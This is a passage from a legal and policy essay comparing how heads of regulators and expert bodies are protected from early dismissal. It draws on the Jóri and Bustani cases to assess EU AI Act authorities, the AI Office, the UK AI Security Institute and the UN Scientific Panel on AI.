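The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary. It reasoned that officials who know the government can end their terms early may fall into "prior compliance", doing what the government wants without being told, which economists would call pandering. The Court didn't require proof that Jóri had done this, because the risk alone was enough. It also held that the reorganisation didn't justify ending his term early. The new authority had essentially the same tasks and had taken over his open files, so Hungary could have changed the institution and still let him finish his term.

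Hungary also argued that if fear of early dismissal makes officials compliant, the hope of reappointment should do the same, yet EU law allows renewable terms. The Court didn't answer this argument, and the GDPR still lets each country decide whether members can serve again. Italy avoids the problem by giving members of its data protection authority a single seven-year term.

### What Jóri obtained

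The judgment came 27 months after Jóri left office and less than six months before his original term would have ended. In this kind of case the Court only declares a breach, and the country must work out how to comply. *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, a commentary in Privacy Laws & Business, concluded that Jóri should get his job back. Instead, Hungary apologised and paid him an agreed sum, and Péterfalvi stayed in office.

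Hungary had told the Court that it could reinstate Jóri only by cutting short Péterfalvi's term, which would repeat the original offence. Hungary created this difficulty itself by giving Péterfalvi a full term straight away. A law could avoid this by making a successor's appointment provisional until the predecessor's case ends.

European courts have sometimes acted faster. National central bank governors have almost the same protection as data protection regulators, but they can also challenge their removal directly before the Court of Justice. In 2019, a year after Latvia suspended its central bank governor, the Court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. When Poland forced many Supreme Court judges into early retirement in 2018, the European Commission asked for an interim order, and the judges were back at work within months.

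### National authorities under the EU AI Act

Each member state must also have authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it sets no minimum term for their members and no grounds for dismissing them. The amendments of July 2026 added neither, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

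A court might still find that a government breached Article 70 by dismissing an official over a decision about a particular AI system. But the official's case would be weaker than Jóri's, in which the Court of Justice relied partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter requires an independent authority for personal data but not for AI. In 2016 the Court also ruled against Spain for ending the terms of two telecommunications regulators early when it merged several agencies, but EU telecommunications law expressly restricted their dismissal.

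The main exception is high-risk AI in areas such as policing, border control and the courts. The AI Act requires a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, to supervise these systems, so the supervisors have the same protection from dismissal.

For other uses of AI, protection depends on national law:

- **Italy** gave most market surveillance under the AI Act to its National Cybersecurity Agency in 2025. The prime minister appoints the agency's director general and can revoke the appointment.
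- **Spain** created a specialised AI agency. Its governing council appoints and removes the director on the proposal of the agency's president, who is also a senior member of the government's digital ministry.
- **Germany's** government chose the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy, as the main authority in its implementing bill. The agency's president has a fixed term, which the government can end early only for an important reason.

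A regulator who ordered a company to withdraw a popular hiring tool could therefore be dismissed for it much more easily in Italy than in Germany. Italy's prime minister also has far more power over the head of the cybersecurity agency than over the members of the authority that acted against ChatGPT.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office supervises the most advanced general-purpose models across the EU. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its decisions are legally the Commission's. Its head is a senior Commission official. The EU's staff rules let the Commission transfer such officials or retire them early "in the interests of the service", without having to prove misconduct.

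This arrangement would not be acceptable for a data protection authority. The legal scholar Peers (2014) explains that the Court of Justice ruled against Austria in 2012 because its data protection authority was formally part of the civil service, which could make it appear partial.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since extended the AI Office's authority to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines and given the office new powers to investigate, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. These changes have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

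The AI Office is part of the Commission, which gives it some protection from national governments, because they are not allowed to instruct commissioners. The Commission itself could put pressure on the office, because it also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. If the Commission feared American tariffs, it could move the head of the AI Office to another post and appoint someone more lenient towards American companies.

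The EU gives much stronger protection to the official who supervises its own institutions' use of AI. The AI Act assigns that task to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss the Supervisor, on essentially the same two grounds as in the GDPR.

The AI Office also has a panel of outside experts who can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission sought 60 experts for renewable 24-month terms. The 2025 implementing rules, reproduced by Springlex (2025), let the AI Office dismiss experts who don't declare their interests properly. That is a sensible ground for dismissal, but an expert whose alerts embarrassed the AI Office would have more reason to worry about not being renewed than about being dismissed.

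### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Like its American counterpart, it began inside a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no law fixing its leaders' terms or limiting the reasons for replacing them. Ministers chose its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth. Its director is a civil servant and can claim unfair dismissal, but that right gives little protection against a transfer to another post.

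Ministers can also change what the institute does. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on security threats, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle had said in November 2024 that legislation would make the institute an arm's-length body, but the government postponed the bill and had not introduced one by the end of 2025. British law already has a stronger model in the Data Protection Act 2018, under which the Information Commissioner could be removed only if both Houses of Parliament asked for it, after a minister had reported serious misconduct or a failure to meet the conditions for the job.

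Such protection would be less valuable to the institute while it can only give advice. Ministers may still want to suppress an embarrassing test result, but a legal right to publish its findings would better protect the institute against that.

### José Bustani and the chemical weapons organisation

The head of an international body can lose the job because of pressure from one powerful member state. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy such weapons and don't make new ones. In May 2000, a year before his four-year term ended, the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. The organisation's founding convention has no clause on dismissing a director-general.

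On 28 February 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked Bustani to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, lack of transparency, damaging staff morale and negligence. Bustani says the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, and inspections there would have made it harder for the United States to justify an invasion.

An American motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's executive council on 21 March. It needed the support of two-thirds of all members, but 17 supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The United States then called for a special session of all member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Slightly fewer than half of the states present voted to dismiss him. Their decision cited a "lack of confidence" in him but no specific misconduct.

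Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear the case because he was not a member of staff and his dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons.

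The judges also found the stated reasons for Bustani's dismissal "extremely vague". They held that fixed terms help protect the heads of international organisations from political pressure, so member states can't have "unfettered discretion" to end those terms early. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had a chance to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. In effect, the tribunal gave him for-cause protection that the convention didn't contain. American law now treats a fixed term without a for-cause clause as much weaker protection.

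The tribunal announced its ruling in July 2003, almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal. It set the decision aside and awarded him his pay until May 2005, minus what the OPCW had already paid him for leaving. It also awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he planned to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries.

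Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had found a successor within about two months of dismissing him. A case note, *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, points out that the head of an international organisation is both an employee and an office-holder. The money compensated Bustani as an employee but did not restore the independence of the office. If he was right about the American motive, his dismissal had already served its purpose, because the invasion of Iraq had begun four months before the ruling.

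### The United Nations panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) has no clause on removing members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends candidates for the 40-member panel, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest before and after appointment. The panel publishes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy, and it can't inspect or regulate anyone.

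The negotiators had considered keeping governments further from the final appointments. Under a draft from May 2025, a committee would have chosen the panel's members. Half of the committee would have been elected from candidates nominated by governments, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

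In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the first members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to two, for terms ending on 11 February 2029. The United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it thought Russia's nominee might have a conflict of interest.

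Without a removal clause, it could be difficult to dismiss a member who hid a payment from an AI company. Conflicts of interest are a real risk because four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke also notes that the panel's leaders must write its rules of procedure. The leaders could include a removal procedure, but it is unclear whether they could dismiss someone the General Assembly appointed.

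A group of states might instead want to remove a member for an unwelcome finding. They could argue that the General Assembly's power to appoint members includes a power to dismiss them. Bustani's case is a good counterargument, but it might not help a panel member in practice. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, and the members aren't UN staff, so they may have no tribunal to hear their complaint.

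States can also change the panel without dismissing anyone. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review due in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end. It could let the panel lapse or replace it with one whose members governments choose directly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's reorganisation broke EU law, but no equivalent court could easily stop the General Assembly from doing something similar.

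The panel also depends on voluntary contributions. The UN says in its *FAQ* that nobody in the organisation reviews or approves the panel's findings. But a donor who dislikes the findings can stop paying. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders without giving amounts or conditions. They don't regard this as evidence of improper influence, but they recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money is tied to particular work.

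Mandatory contributions would help but wouldn't remove the problem. The OPCW's members must contribute to its budget, yet Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its payments if he stayed.

Panel members may also face pressure from their own governments. In the 1980s Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu from travelling to present a report he was writing for a UN human rights body. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that Mazilu was entitled to legal protection as a UN expert, even against his own country. Romania's government fell a week later, before it was clear whether it would comply.

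### Why compensation is a weak deterrent

Jóri and Bustani both won their cases, but their successors kept the jobs. Two deputy directors-general of the World Trade Organization (WTO) waited longer for a ruling. In February 2026, nearly five years after the WTO's head ended their contracts, the International Labour Organization's tribunal ordered the WTO to compensate them (Kanth, 2026, *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*).

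Compensation does little to discourage a powerful state, partly because the organisation pays it, not the state. The United States provided roughly a fifth of the OPCW's budget, so its share of the €50,000 awarded for Bustani's moral injury was about €10,000. A government that thought an official was obstructing its foreign policy would hardly notice that cost.

The prospect of compensation can still make an official braver, as severance can for a chief executive, but it doesn't stop a successor from reversing the official's decisions. A treaty creating an international AI regulator could keep the regulator's head in office until an independent panel had heard the charges, perhaps within 60 days.

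### The democratic objection

Chief Justice Roberts objected in *Slaughter* that voters can't hold insulated regulators to account. Germany had raised a similar objection in a case the Court of Justice decided in 2010. Its state governments supervised the authorities that enforced data protection law against private companies. Germany argued that this supervision made them democratically accountable, because they answered to a government that answered to parliament. Advocate General Ján Mazák, an adviser to the Court, agreed, but the judges found that the supervision broke EU law. Peers describes the ruling as a finding of "too much parliamentary accountability", although governments had direct control.

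The Court replied that democracy doesn't require the government to control every public body. Parliament can decide what a regulator may do and require it to report on its work. Parliament or the government can appoint the regulator's leaders, and courts can review its decisions. The GDPR now requires annual reports from regulators and allows financial audits that don't interfere with their independence.

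This reply is fairly persuasive for data protection, where legislators have written detailed rules and judges can check whether the regulator followed them. It is less persuasive if an AI regulator also has to decide how much risk the public should accept, because a judge can't easily say whether a 1% chance of a serious accident was acceptable unless the legislature has set a limit.

Courts may also correct a regulator's excessive caution more often than its carelessness, because a developer has a strong reason to sue when a regulator halts its product, while people exposed to a dangerous product may not know it. The GDPR partly addresses this by letting individuals take a data protection authority to court if it doesn't handle their complaint. The AI Act lets people complain to a national authority but doesn't give them a matching right to sue it.

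Other regulators can correct a lenient one too. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and critics have long accused the Irish data protection authority of treating them too gently. Under the GDPR, a board of all the national authorities can issue binding decisions when they disagree about cross-border cases. In 2023 it required the Irish authority, which had not proposed a fine, to fine Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was €1.2 billion. The board could overrule the Irish authority's decision but had no power to dismiss its head.
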